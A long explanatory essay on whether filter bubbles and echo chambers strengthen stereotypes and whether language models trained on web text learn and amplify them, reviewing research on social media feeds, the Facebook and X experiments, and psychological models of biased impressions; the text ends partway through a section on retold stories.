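# Filter bubbles, echo chambers and the amplification of stereotypes in language models' training data

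## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Filter bubbles and echo chambers are settings in which people see a narrow range of information and opinion. In a filter bubble, software narrows the range by personalising what each user sees. In an echo chamber, people mostly meet views like their own, which reinforces those views. Critics of social media have long blamed both for political division. A newer worry is about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to write from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. If people online see a distorted picture of one another and write accordingly, a model trained on their writing may learn their stereotypes and reproduce them in exaggerated form for the public.

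### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" around 2010 and popularised it in his 2011 book of that name. In *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, he described web filters as prediction engines that use what a user and similar users have done to infer what the user will want next. The result is "a unique universe of information for each of us". Pariser granted that people have always chosen media to suit themselves, but he thought the filter bubble differed from a partisan newspaper or a golf channel in three ways: each user is alone in it, it is invisible because Google does not tell users who it thinks they are, and users do not choose to enter it as they would choose to turn on Fox News. Pariser was writing about search engines and personalised news as well as Facebook. The standard example today is a social media feed with engagement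 ranking, which orders posts by how likely the user is to click, reply or share.

The older idea of the echo chamber puts more weight on choice. Ten years before Pariser's book, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001), in *Democracy and the Internet*, worried about the "Daily Me", Nicholas Negroponte's name for a news package that each reader designs in advance. Social scientists use the term selective exposure for the underlying habit of choosing sources that agree with one's views. Sunstein linked it to group polarisation, the finding that like-minded people tend to become more extreme in their views after talking among themselves. In an example close to the subject of stereotypes, white participants inclined to racial prejudice became less willing after discussion to accept that white racism was responsible for conditions facing African Americans in cities, while white participants without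 that inclination became more willing to accept it. Sunstein offered two explanations, neither of which requires an algorithm: members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for their own side, and they shift their positions to look good to one another.

Sunstein's central claims in *#Republic* (2018) concern the kind of communication a democracy needs, and he wrote that they "are not empirical". He discussed the algorithms of Facebook and Google, but acknowledged that many people dislike echo chambers and read widely. In a 2017 interview that Harvard Law School republished, he declined to say that people had become more isolated from diverse views than before. Researchers still dispute how far feeds and networks narrow what people see.

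The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks that much of this dispute confuses two problems, not hearing other voices and distrusting them. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), Nguyen uses "epistemic bubble" for the first problem. An epistemic bubble can leave out relevant voices by any route, whether an algorithm or a choice of friends or neighbourhood, so a filter bubble is one kind of epistemic bubble. People inside an epistemic bubble have not heard the other side, and have no particular reason to dismiss it when they do. Nguyen uses "echo chamber" more narrowly than usual, for a community whose shared beliefs include reasons to regard outsiders as unreliable or dishonest.

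Outside views can reach such a community without changing its beliefs. They may even strengthen those beliefs if a trusted leader has predicted what outsiders would say. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that a Washington pizzeria housed a child trafficking ring. A believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered. Members of the online forum where the theory had grown concluded that he was a paid actor.

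The distinction between lacking other voices and distrusting them changes what counts as evidence. James Nelson and James Webster found that American liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites and spend comparable amounts of time on them, and concluded that filter bubbles and echo chambers do not exist. Nguyen replied that these data are evidence only against the claim that people don't encounter other voices. He is right about the logic, but his version of the echo chamber is much harder to measure, because browsing logs don't show whether people trust what they read. Most studies of feeds use "echo chamber" in the broad sense, so a finding that echo chambers are rare usually means that people saw other views, whether or not they believed any of them. We would also expect the two conditions to affect writing differently, with omissions from people who lack other voices and open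 disparagement of outsiders from people who have learned to distrust them.

### Stereotypes

A stereotype is a generalised belief about the members of a social group, for instance that nurses are women or that old people dislike computers. In everyday usage, a belief often has to be false to count as a stereotype, but many people who study the subject have dropped that condition. The philosopher Erin Beeghly argued against it in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?* (2021). In her 2025 book, any characterisation of a group as a collective entity counts as a stereotype, according to *Book Review* (Puddifoot, 2026). On this broad usage, a stereotype may be accurate, exaggerated or false.

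In *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the psychologist Lee Jussim gives a logical reason for the change. If every belief about a group is a stereotype, stereotypes cannot all be false, because two groups either differ or do not, and one of those beliefs must be true. If only false beliefs are stereotypes, researchers must prove a belief false before calling it a stereotype, and they have rarely done so.

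Jussim also holds that many stereotypes are fairly accurate. He counts more than 50 studies that compare beliefs with an outside measure, such as census figures. Nearly all the correlations between the two exceed 0.5 when beliefs are averaged across a group of people, and about half do for individuals' beliefs. Bian and Cimpian dispute his view. They argue that most stereotypes are generic statements, like "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", which people accept although few mosquitoes carry it. A high correlation also doesn't show that people judge the size of group differences correctly. If the true rates for three groups are 30, 40 and 50 percent and someone guesses 10, 40 and 70, the correlation is perfect even though the guesses triple every difference.

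Such exaggeration may be common. Jussim himself reports that political stereotypes, such as beliefs about Democrats and Republicans, generally overstate real differences. In *Stereotypes* (2016), the economists Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues model how this could happen. People in their model judge a group by the types that are more common in it than in a comparison group, so their beliefs exaggerate a real difference, especially when the groups are similar.

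Even an accurate stereotype can be harmful. An employer who rejects an applicant because of a correct average for her group has still failed to assess her as an individual. Puddifoot lists several wrongs that Beeghly considers: failing to treat people as individuals, prejudice, harm or disrespect, and damage to equality and freedom. Beeghly thinks none of them covers every case. Puddifoot finds the account compelling but doubts that it gives people who disagree about a particular case any way to settle it.

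Bias amplification means that a language model's output shows a stronger association, such as the one between women and nursing, than its training text does. In this example, the comparison is between the share of nurses who are women in the output and the share in the training text, not the real share. A model that amplifies its data can therefore be more accurate than the data, if the data understated a real difference, and a model that copies its data exactly can still mislead.

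### How a language model learns

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a critique of large language models, defines a language model as a system trained to predict how likely a piece of text is, given the text before or around it. Developers begin by assembling a training corpus, the body of text from which the model will learn. Much of it comes from programs that crawl the web and save pages. Because a raw crawl contains a lot of junk, developers usually run a quality filter, a program that selects the pages good enough to keep.

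In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a vast amount of text. A token may be a word or a fragment of one. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

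Suppose that in the training corpus the words "the nurse said that" come before "she" 90 times in 100 and before "he" the other 10. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If the model gives "she" a probability of p and "he" the rest, its average penalty is −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p), which is smallest when p is 0.9. Pretraining thus pushes the model to match the corpus, whatever the true share of women among nurses. It does not by itself push the model to exaggerate the stereotype, so any exaggeration must have another cause. One possible cause is the way a program uses the model's probabilities to choose words. If it always picks the most likely word, it will write "she" every time.

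After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on chosen examples of good answers, and on ratings that people or other models give to its answers, so that highly rated kinds of answer become more likely. This stage can suppress a stereotype that the model learned earlier. It can also add a slant that reflects the views of whoever picks the examples and rates the answers. Bender and colleagues wrote before chatbots with extensive post-training reached the public, so their claims about the models of 2021 may not apply to current ones.

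### The argument in five claims

Put together, these pieces make a chain:

1. **Exposure narrows.** Personalised feeds and people's own choices reduce the range of views, and of other people, that users meet online.
2. **Narrow exposure strengthens stereotypes.** People who see less of other groups, or see them only through their own side's eyes, come to hold stronger generalised beliefs about them.
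3. **Training corpora over-represent the resulting text.** What these people write makes up a larger share of the corpus than their share of the population would warrant.
4. **Models learn the stereotypes and exaggerate them.** This is the claim of bias amplification.
5. **The output returns.** People read it, and some of it enters the corpora of later models as synthetic text, meaning text written by a model.

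The last claim turns the chain into a feedback loop, a process whose output changes its own later input.

The argument draws mostly on two works, neither of which makes it in full. In "Bias on the Web" (2018), the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates described a "vicious cycle". In his example, a blogger searches for a topic, quotes a few of the highly ranked pages and publishes a new page, which adds to the material that search engines rank. His data, partly from his own research, included a 2009 sample of almost 40,000 active Facebook users, in which 7 percent of users wrote half the posts, and a 2008 study that found about 35 percent of the content on Chile's web was duplicated. These figures measure concentration and copying, not stereotypes. For stereotypes, he cited research on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from text to represent words. Embeddings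 learned from American news paired "she" with "nurse" and "he" with "surgeon".

Baeza-Yates also mentioned the filter bubble, but his remarks complicate the five-claim argument. He wrote that personalisation affects what users see but not the content of the web. The argument therefore needs an extra step between the two, in which users change what they write because of what they saw.

Bender and colleagues connect the web to language models in the fourth section of their paper, which argues that dominant viewpoints gain an advantage at every stage of producing training data, from who has internet access, through who feels welcome on a site, to which pages crawlers find and filters keep. They expect models trained on this data to amplify its biases. The section cites other people's surveys of who writes online and contains no new measurements. They note that nobody had measured what the filter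 used for GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, removed besides unintelligible pages. They attribute the skew to unequal access, harassment, moderation and filtering rather than to personalised feeds. All four could distort a corpus even if every user saw a balanced feed.

In their sixth section, they "foresee" that models will reproduce and even amplify bias, that people will spread the text, and that both readers and future models will absorb it. To support the claim about amplification, they cite research by Gehman and colleagues, which they describe elsewhere as showing that models can produce toxic sentences after harmless prompts. That finding compares the output with the prompts, so it does not establish that the output was more toxic than the training corpus.

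Within days of the final version appearing, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2021) endorsed most of its content but raised objections in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*. He made two points about training data. The first is that its quality matters, not its size. Bender and colleagues show that a large corpus is not automatically diverse, but in his view that gives no reason to think a large corpus of good text would be worse than a small one. Second, he read Bender and colleagues as asking for models that reflect the world as they think it should be, and argued that a model that reflects language as people use it is at least as legitimate. A program that screens messages for abuse has to recognise slurs, and a historian who uses a model to study a past society wants that society's prejudices left in.

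One of the readers who replied underneath agreed that a model of language use should reflect actual use, but doubted that web text is a fair sample of it, or that models use offensive language only as often as it appears in their training data. I think this is the weak spot in the argument the reader was answering.

Goldberg's defence of the faithful model works only if the corpus resembles the language people use and the model resembles the corpus. If the third and fourth claims are true, neither condition holds.

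### Why the claims can fail separately

Researchers have already had trouble establishing a shorter loop. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) considers only recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos for users. It divides the loop into what users engage with, what the system shows them and what they think. Studies have found that each of these influences the next in at least some settings. For example, bots that watch partisan videos are shown more of them, and watching more Fox News has a modest effect on how people vote. But the effects tend to be small or depend on context, and different teams measured different things. One study of filter bubbles counted visits to news sites with opposing politics, while another scored the slant of YouTube's recommendations. Stray and colleagues conclude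 that, together, such results are not yet evidence for a complete loop.

The five-claim chain can fail at more points. A feed could narrow someone's political news without changing how that person regards women or immigrants. People could hold stronger stereotypes but voice them mainly in private groups that web crawlers never reach. Post-training could suppress much of what a model learned in pretraining, and developers could screen synthetic text out of the next corpus. Even if each claim had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 33 percent.

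The later claims can also be true without the earlier ones. Novels, newspaper archives and old encyclopaedias are full of stereotypes that predate any feed, and a model can learn from those. A model could therefore exaggerate gender stereotypes even if feeds hardly narrow what people see, so proof that it does would not be evidence of filter bubbles. Much of the research on feeds measures political views, while much of the research on models measures gender stereotypes. Anyone who combines the two has to assume that findings about political views also apply to gender stereotypes.

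## Do feeds and online networks narrow what people see?

An American's Facebook feed could be almost entirely liberal for several reasons. She may have chosen to follow liberal newspapers and pages. Her friends may be liberal because most people she met at university and at work were. Social scientists call this tendency of similar people to form ties homophily. Or Facebook may have learned that she clicks on liberal posts and moved them to the top. Only this last cause, engagement ranking, makes her feed a filter bubble. If Facebook switched the ranking off, her choices and her friends would still give her a mostly liberal feed.

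Choice, company and ranking also affect one another. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* notes that the systems that select content rely partly on friendships, partisanship and previous viewing. A ranking program can therefore magnify preferences that users already have. It can also change whom they follow by showing them posts from strangers. Researchers cannot separate these causes by looking only at the finished feed, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that change only the ranking.

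### Why studies of echo chambers disagree

Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, examined 129 quantitative studies of social media from before 2024. They found that 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. The review uses "echo chamber" for filter bubbles as well, so not all 76 studies are evidence that software narrows what people see. Hartmann and colleagues also acknowledge that journals may prefer positive findings, which could inflate the count.

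The results depended heavily on method. In 85 of the studies, researchers analysed large sets of platform data by computer. Typically they collected records of who followed, liked or reposted whom, built a network from these links, and ran a program that finds clusters of densely connected users. If the members of a cluster shared a political leaning, they counted it as an echo chamber. Studies of this type usually find echo chambers, while surveys that ask people about everything they read and watch usually don't.

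Both can be right. A Labour supporter in Leeds might repost 40 political posts in a month, all by other Labour supporters, and a network study of reposts would place her deep inside a Labour cluster. In the same month she might watch the BBC news most evenings, see stories from her local paper on Facebook and read the Daily Mail at her father's house, so a survey of her whole media diet would show varied sources. Reposts show whom she amplifies rather than everything that reaches her. People mostly repost what they agree with, so a map of reposts could show separate clusters even if everybody saw the same posts. The type of link also matters. On the Chinese platform Weibo, one team in the review found that reposting promoted polarisation while commenting fostered consensus.

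*Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a Reuters Institute literature review with evidence up to about 2021, argues that data from a single platform cannot identify an echo chamber, because almost nobody uses only one platform. It cites estimates that 6 to 8 percent of the British public are in politically partisan online news echo chambers. In most of the seven countries covered by a 2020 survey, about 5 percent of people used only news sources that leaned the same way. The figure passed 10 percent only in the United States.

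These small numbers come from a lenient test, in which one source with a politically mixed audience is enough to place a person outside the echo chamber, however little attention she pays to it. People also overstate how much news they use, and *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* describes how hard it is for them to recall news they reached through social media or a search engine. Software that logs browsing doesn't rely on memory, but activity inside apps such as Facebook is hard to record this way. Many people also get so little news that there is hardly any to narrow. In a 2021 survey, about a quarter of British internet users said they got no online news in a typical week.

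The Reuters Institute found no support for the idea that search engines and social media cause filter bubbles. In most of the studies it reviewed, people who relied on them saw slightly more varied news than people who did not. A search may return an article from an outlet the user would never visit, and someone who opens Facebook to look at a friend's photographs may come across a news story. Strong partisans chose more news from their own side but generally did not avoid the other side's.

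The network studies deserve more weight in the argument about training data than the Reuters Institute gives them. A person may see varied news on television and still do all her writing among people who agree with her, and a web crawler can collect her writing but not her viewing habits. A person's whole media diet is still the better measure of what she is exposed to.

Location may also explain some of the disagreement. Of the 129 studies, 54 covered the United States. Hartmann and colleagues found support for echo chambers more often in American and British studies than in German, French or Dutch ones. They suggest that divided societies may produce divided networks, rather than the reverse.

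### The Facebook and Instagram experiments of 2020

Outside researchers can rarely see what a platform shows its users. During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, let a team of academics see this and test changes to the feeds of consenting users. Meta employees worked on the studies, but the academics had the final say over the text and Meta could not block publication.

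Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, began with data on all active adult users in the United States. A Facebook program estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Friends who scored 0.4 or below counted as liberal, and those at 0.6 or above as conservative. Pages and groups took the average score of their audiences. For the median user, 50.4 percent of the content in the feed came from like-minded sources and 14.7 percent from sources with opposing politics. About a fifth of the platform's 231 million American users, or more than 45 million people, got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

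These figures are a better measure of whose posts people see than of which views they see. A conservative's picture of her dog counts as content from a like-minded source when a conservative friend sees it. Political posts made up only 6.9 percent of the median user's feed, and news made up 6.7 percent.

The experiment then tested whether a more mixed feed changes people's attitudes. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen part of the 23,377 participants. On a typical day, comparison users saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while treated users saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Most of the freed space went to sources with no clear leaning, and the share from the other side rose only from 20.7 to 27.9 percent. Treated users also became more likely to click or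 comment on the like-minded posts they still saw, so their own preferences partly offset the change.

None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably. They included affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, a shift that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

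That experiment changed the mix of sources but kept the ranking. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, removed the ranking for some users and showed them the newest posts first. On Facebook, these users saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, as would be expected if engagement ranking narrows feeds.

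The chronological feed had mixed effects. According to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), a summary by one of the research centres involved, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8 percent on Facebook and political content by 15.2 percent, while uncivil posts fell by 43 percent. People with the chronological feed spent 37 percent more time on the platforms each day than the average American user, compared with 73 percent more for those with the usual feed. After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant change in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

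Another study from the project found that many links to political news reached mainly conservatives or mainly liberals. Audiences were more divided for links from pages and groups than for links from individual users. This suggests that the pages and groups people choose narrow their political news more than their friends do, although Facebook ranked all of these posts and the comparison cannot remove the influence of that ranking.

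### Meta's emergency changes

The experiment compared a chronological feed with Facebook's ordinary feed, which changed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking around the election, designed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent from 3 November, nearly six weeks into the experiment.

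The comparison group may therefore have seen unusually little untrustworthy content. Guess and colleagues' results imply that its feed contained 40.9 percent less of it than the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had cut untrustworthy content by 24 percent for the whole three months, the gap under normal ranking would have been about 22 percent. The difference between these two gaps is a rough upper estimate of the distortion, since the drop began partway through. Bagchi and colleagues add that the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently, and that a surge in misinformation around the election may have hidden part of the changes' effect.

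Their data are directly relevant to misinformation. The emergency changes may have hidden an effect on polarisation, but the data do not establish this. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a critique of research that companies help to run, describes the changes as an effort to reduce polarisation and criticises the original papers for not mentioning them explicitly. It also objects to academics relying on a platform's own classifiers. That objection applies to the finding about like-minded sources, which depends on Facebook's estimates of who is liberal or conservative.

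Nobody can repeat the experiments under the same conditions. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, under pressure from TikTok. The Instagram results, published in 2023, therefore describe a version of the product that had been replaced two years earlier.

### Search engines and YouTube

Research on search engines has given little support to Pariser's original concerns about personalised search. *Novelty in News Search*, a study of search results during the 2020 American elections, describes the fear of filter bubbles as overstated on current evidence and notes that search engines can increase the variety of news sources people use. However, audits of Google have repeatedly found that a few large news organisations dominate the results, so the range of sources can be narrow even without personalisation.

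YouTube seems a more likely place for a filter bubble, because the site keeps suggesting what to watch next. Researchers have tested this with automated accounts that imitate viewers, with conflicting results. One team concluded that YouTube directs right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos. Another gave its accounts the viewing histories of real people and found that an extremist history soon stopped affecting the recommendations once the account switched to moderate videos. Automated accounts can show what YouTube recommends, but not whether the recommendations change viewers' opinions.

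Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested people instead, on a website they built to look like YouTube and filled with videos and recommendations from the real site. In three of their four experiments, participants answered questions about their views and returned a week later to watch a first video about gun control or the minimum wage. The site then offered four more. In the slanted version, three took the same side as the video just watched. In the balanced version, two took each side. Participants could choose up to five videos, which took 15 to 30 minutes, and then answered questions again. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people to sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level.

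Across the four experiments, with 8,883 participants, the recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but did not substantially change their political attitudes. An important strength of the design is that participants chose their videos, as they would at home, and the recommendations were more slanted than those on YouTube at the time. But half an hour is a short time to radicalise anyone, and Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small group of susceptible people.

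### Switching the algorithm on and off at X

In the Meta experiments, everyone had been using an algorithmic feed before the researchers took it away. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested what happens when people start using one. They ran the experiment in the summer of 2023, without help from X (formerly Twitter). At the time, X let users choose between two tabs. "Following" showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. "For you", the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from accounts they didn't follow.

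The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Before the study, about 3,760 of them had used the algorithmic feed and about 1,200 the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table shows the effect of each switch, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

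| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

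All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. On an index combining all the questions on policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved opinion by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The group that had it switched off was three times as large as the other, so a small sample does not explain the lack of an effect.

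To compare the algorithmic and chronological feeds, the researchers asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each tab, and several hundred agreed. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feeds and 17.1 percent of the algorithmic ones, while the share of liberal posts rose by only about one percentage point. The share of posts from news organisations fell from 26.7 percent in the chronological feeds to 11.3 percent in the algorithmic ones, while posts from political activists became more common and entertainment posts increased the most.

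The most likely reason for the one-way effect is that people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds would then have contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than those of participants who had never switched. Users who returned to the "Following" tab would therefore keep seeing posts from those accounts. For the same reason, a chronological feed does not show long-standing users what they would have seen if the algorithm had never existed.

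This account is plausible but incomplete. Among people who switched to the algorithmic feed, 11.7 percent followed at least one conservative account, against 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. That gap is smaller than the one in views of Zelensky. Some people who already followed a conservative account may have added others, but the posts that the algorithm inserted probably persuaded people too. The two groups may also have differed from the start. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such traits and still found the asymmetry. They concede that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to reject the default feed and to react differently to new content.

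The algorithm had no detectable effect on affective polarisation or party loyalty, whether people switched it on or off, and the estimate for switching it on was almost exactly zero. Participants changed their minds about a prosecution and a foreign leader without liking the other party any less. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about parties are too settled to shift in a few weeks, although they note that other researchers have changed these feelings on X by re-ranking hostile posts. A feed can therefore change opinions without increasing hostility between parties, and a study that measures only polarisation can miss the change.

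### What the X experiment means for the Meta results

After the X experiment, the Meta studies' null results look like weaker evidence that feeds have no influence on politics. The participants had used Facebook and Instagram before the studies began, many of them for years, and when the ranking changed they kept the friends, pages and groups they already had. If ranking had shaped those connections, its influence would have persisted in the chronological feed. Nyhan and colleagues raised a similar possibility in their own paper, warning that reducing like-minded content might not reverse the effects of increasing it.

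The X result does not prove that Facebook changed anyone's politics the same way. X attracts people who want political content, and its algorithm reflects the aims of its owner, Elon Musk. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on Facebook, which would require people who had never used its ranked feed. The Meta studies do show that three months of different ranking did little to change existing users' attitudes, which matters to anyone hoping to reduce polarisation by adjusting a feed, but they can't show how users formed those attitudes.

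In the X experiment, the algorithm had influenced whom people chose to follow, so it was partly responsible for any narrowing that remained in a chronological feed. This weakens the case for attributing all of that narrowing to users' own choices and social circles, as researchers often do.

### A tilted feed is not a filter bubble

X's algorithm increased the conservative share of political content for both Democrats and other users. Among Democrats, that share rose from 5.4 percent in the chronological feed to 9.3 percent in the algorithmic one, which made their feeds slightly more mixed. Among Republicans and independents, it rose from 52.4 to 54.2 percent. This mostly doesn't fit the pattern of a filter bubble, which would make a liberal's feed more liberal and a conservative's more conservative. The opinions of Republicans and independents shifted, probably because they were readier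 to accept the message, while those of Democrats barely moved.

The exception was posts by political activists, where the algorithm favoured each user's own side, as the filter bubble theory predicts. But the 5.4 percent figure suggests that much of the narrowing came from whom people followed. Democrats saw very few conservative posts even in a feed with no ranking, because they followed few conservatives.

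Feeds that push everyone in the same political direction could affect a training corpus more than feeds that push groups apart. If feeds pushed liberals and conservatives apart by equal amounts, and both wrote about as much as before, the average political position of their text might barely change, whereas a push in one direction would shift it. None of the experiments tested this, because none measured what participants wrote about politics before and after.

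The studies did not measure stereotypes either. Their closest measure, affective polarisation, records how warmly people feel towards a party rather than what they believe its members are like. The measures of exposure covered only political groups. Facebook's classifier sorted friends and pages by politics alone, so a feed it scored as balanced between left and right might not have contained any posts by immigrants.

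## How does limited exposure strengthen a stereotype?

For limited exposure to strengthen a stereotype, something has to push a person's beliefs in one direction and keep them there. A feed with no posts by immigrants does not by itself give its reader a stereotype about them, and she may have no opinion of them or only a vague one. Psychologists have studied three ways that limited exposure can strengthen a stereotype. People avoid groups that made a bad impression on them, so they never find out that the impression was wrong. Stories about a group become more stereotyped as people retell them. Search results and feeds can show a group in misleading proportions. None of these requires a filter bubble, although personalisation could make the avoidance and the misleading proportions worse.

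### Bad impressions that nobody corrects

People tend to keep meeting those they like and to stop meeting those they dislike. Denrell (2005), in *Why Most People Disapprove of Me*, argued that this habit is enough to bias their impressions, even if they give every experience equal weight. Later meetings correct a first impression that is too good, but one that is too bad leads to fewer meetings, so the error tends to last longer.

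An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 70 percent of encounters with members of some group are good, and that a person withdraws for ever as soon as her bad encounters outnumber her good ones. Call the chance that she ever withdraws w. With probability 0.3 her first encounter is bad and she leaves at once. With probability 0.7 it is good, which puts her one ahead. To withdraw after that, she must first lose her lead and then fall one behind. Each of those two drops has the same chance, w, so

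w = 0.3 + 0.7w²

The solutions are 1 and 0.3/0.7. The smaller one applies because good encounters are more common, so her tally tends to rise. She therefore has about a 43 percent chance of eventually giving up on a group that treats her well 70 percent of the time.

Of the people who withdraw, 70 percent do so after a single meeting. Everyone who withdraws has had more bad encounters than good ones, so judging by their own experience, the group is mostly unpleasant. Those who stay eventually learn the true share of good encounters. If everyone believes their own experience, the average estimate across the population is that about 45 percent of encounters are good. If people were more patient and left only when bad encounters outnumbered good ones by two, 18 percent would withdraw instead of 43 percent.

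The example assumes that people are free to leave. People who share an office have to keep meeting each other, so they will probably revise a bad first impression. Denrell suggested that this could explain why people think better of those who live near them. Avoidance also leaves people with small samples, which make a group look more uniform than it is. The variance of three randomly chosen members around their own mean is, on average, only two thirds of the whole group's variance, compared with 97 percent for 30 members.

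*Negativity Bias in Intergroup Contact* (Paolini, Gibbs and colleagues, 2024) tested the theory by combining 238 samples of people who had reported good or bad contact with another group. Bad contact had an average correlation of 0.37 with greater prejudice, and good contact had one of 0.23 with less prejudice. If avoidance causes this imbalance, it should be larger where people are free to avoid one another. The paper used eight measures of that freedom, and the imbalance grew with freedom on only four. The most direct measure seems to be whether people could opt out of the contact itself. On that measure, the imbalance was larger among people who could not opt out, although only seven samples of bad contact came from such people. The correlations may also arise partly because prejudiced people have worse encounters, or remember them as worse. Avoidance probably contributes to prejudice,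 but these results are weak evidence that it does.

### Favourites that begin with good luck

A false belief about groups can also start with a pleasant encounter. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, simulated a program that repeatedly asks for help from one of four groups. It starts by estimating that half of each group will help. If a member of the red group helps, its estimate for the group rises to 67 percent, and a second success raises it to 75 percent. The estimates for the other three groups stay at 50 percent. The program is more likely to pick groups with high estimates, so it keeps returning to the red group and collects little information about the rest.

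Ninety percent of every group would have helped. The program does well at its task because the red group is as good as any other, but it wrongly estimates that the red group is better.

People playing a similar game made the same mistake. In a fictional city, they made 40 requests for help with a small business, each to a member of one of four invented groups, and earned one cent for each success. In every group, the true rate of helping was again 90 percent. Participants who chose their own partners went to their favourite group 22 times on average and to their lowest-rated group five times. They guessed that 86 percent of the favourite group would help and 42 percent of the lowest-rated one. When software assigned partners evenly, the guesses ranged only from 76 to 93 percent.

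The error depends on what people expect at first. Someone who assumed that nearly all strangers are helpful would have no reason to underrate the groups she had not tried. The favourite group also depends on luck, so one participant may prefer Tufas and another Wekis. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments concern individuals' beliefs, not stereotypes shared across a society.

When developers pool the writing of millions of people into training data, random errors in what those people believe largely cancel out. Errors from avoidance do not, because everyone who withdraws from a group too early errs in the same direction.

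### When a feed does the withdrawing

In a second experiment, with 2,005 people, Bai and colleagues tested whether people have to make the choices themselves. Some participants saw a replay of another participant's choices of partner and their results. Their guesses ranged from 89 percent for the top group to 54 percent for the bottom one, a slightly wider spread than the 84 to 52 percent among people who chose for themselves. Among participants who met all four groups equally often, guesses ranged from 90 to 68 percent. A narrow sample can therefore mislead people even when someone else has selected it, as the filter bubble argument requires. But the replayed choices came from a person looking for helpful partners, and feeds are designed for a different purpose.

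Engagement ranking can promote posts that a user dislikes if she responds to them. If she scrolls past friendly posts by members of some group and argues with the rude ones, her feed may show her more of the rude ones. She still meets the group, but through its most irritating members, and each encounter makes her more confident in a false belief about it. Further meetings would therefore worsen her bad impression, whereas in Denrell's theory they correct it.

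In another respect, a feed does less damage than a person's own decision to end contact with a group. The typical American Facebook user in Nyhan and colleagues' data still saw some posts from the other political side. In the 70 percent example, people who meet the group less often take longer to discover the truth, but they still discover it unless contact ends completely.

Pariser pointed out that a filter bubble is invisible. A Facebook user may therefore take the posts she sees for a fair sample, whereas someone who crosses the road to avoid a neighbour knows she is avoiding him and can allow for that when she judges him.

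### What happens to a story when people retell it

People also form beliefs about groups they have never met, based on what others tell them. People tend to remember details that fit a stereotype and forget those that don't, and small differences add up over several retellings. Suppose, for illustration, that each retelling keeps 80 percent of the details that fit and 60 percent of those that don't. After five retellings, 33 percent of the fitting details and 8 percent of the others remain. A story that began with equal numbers of each now has about four details that fit the stereotype for every one that doesn't.

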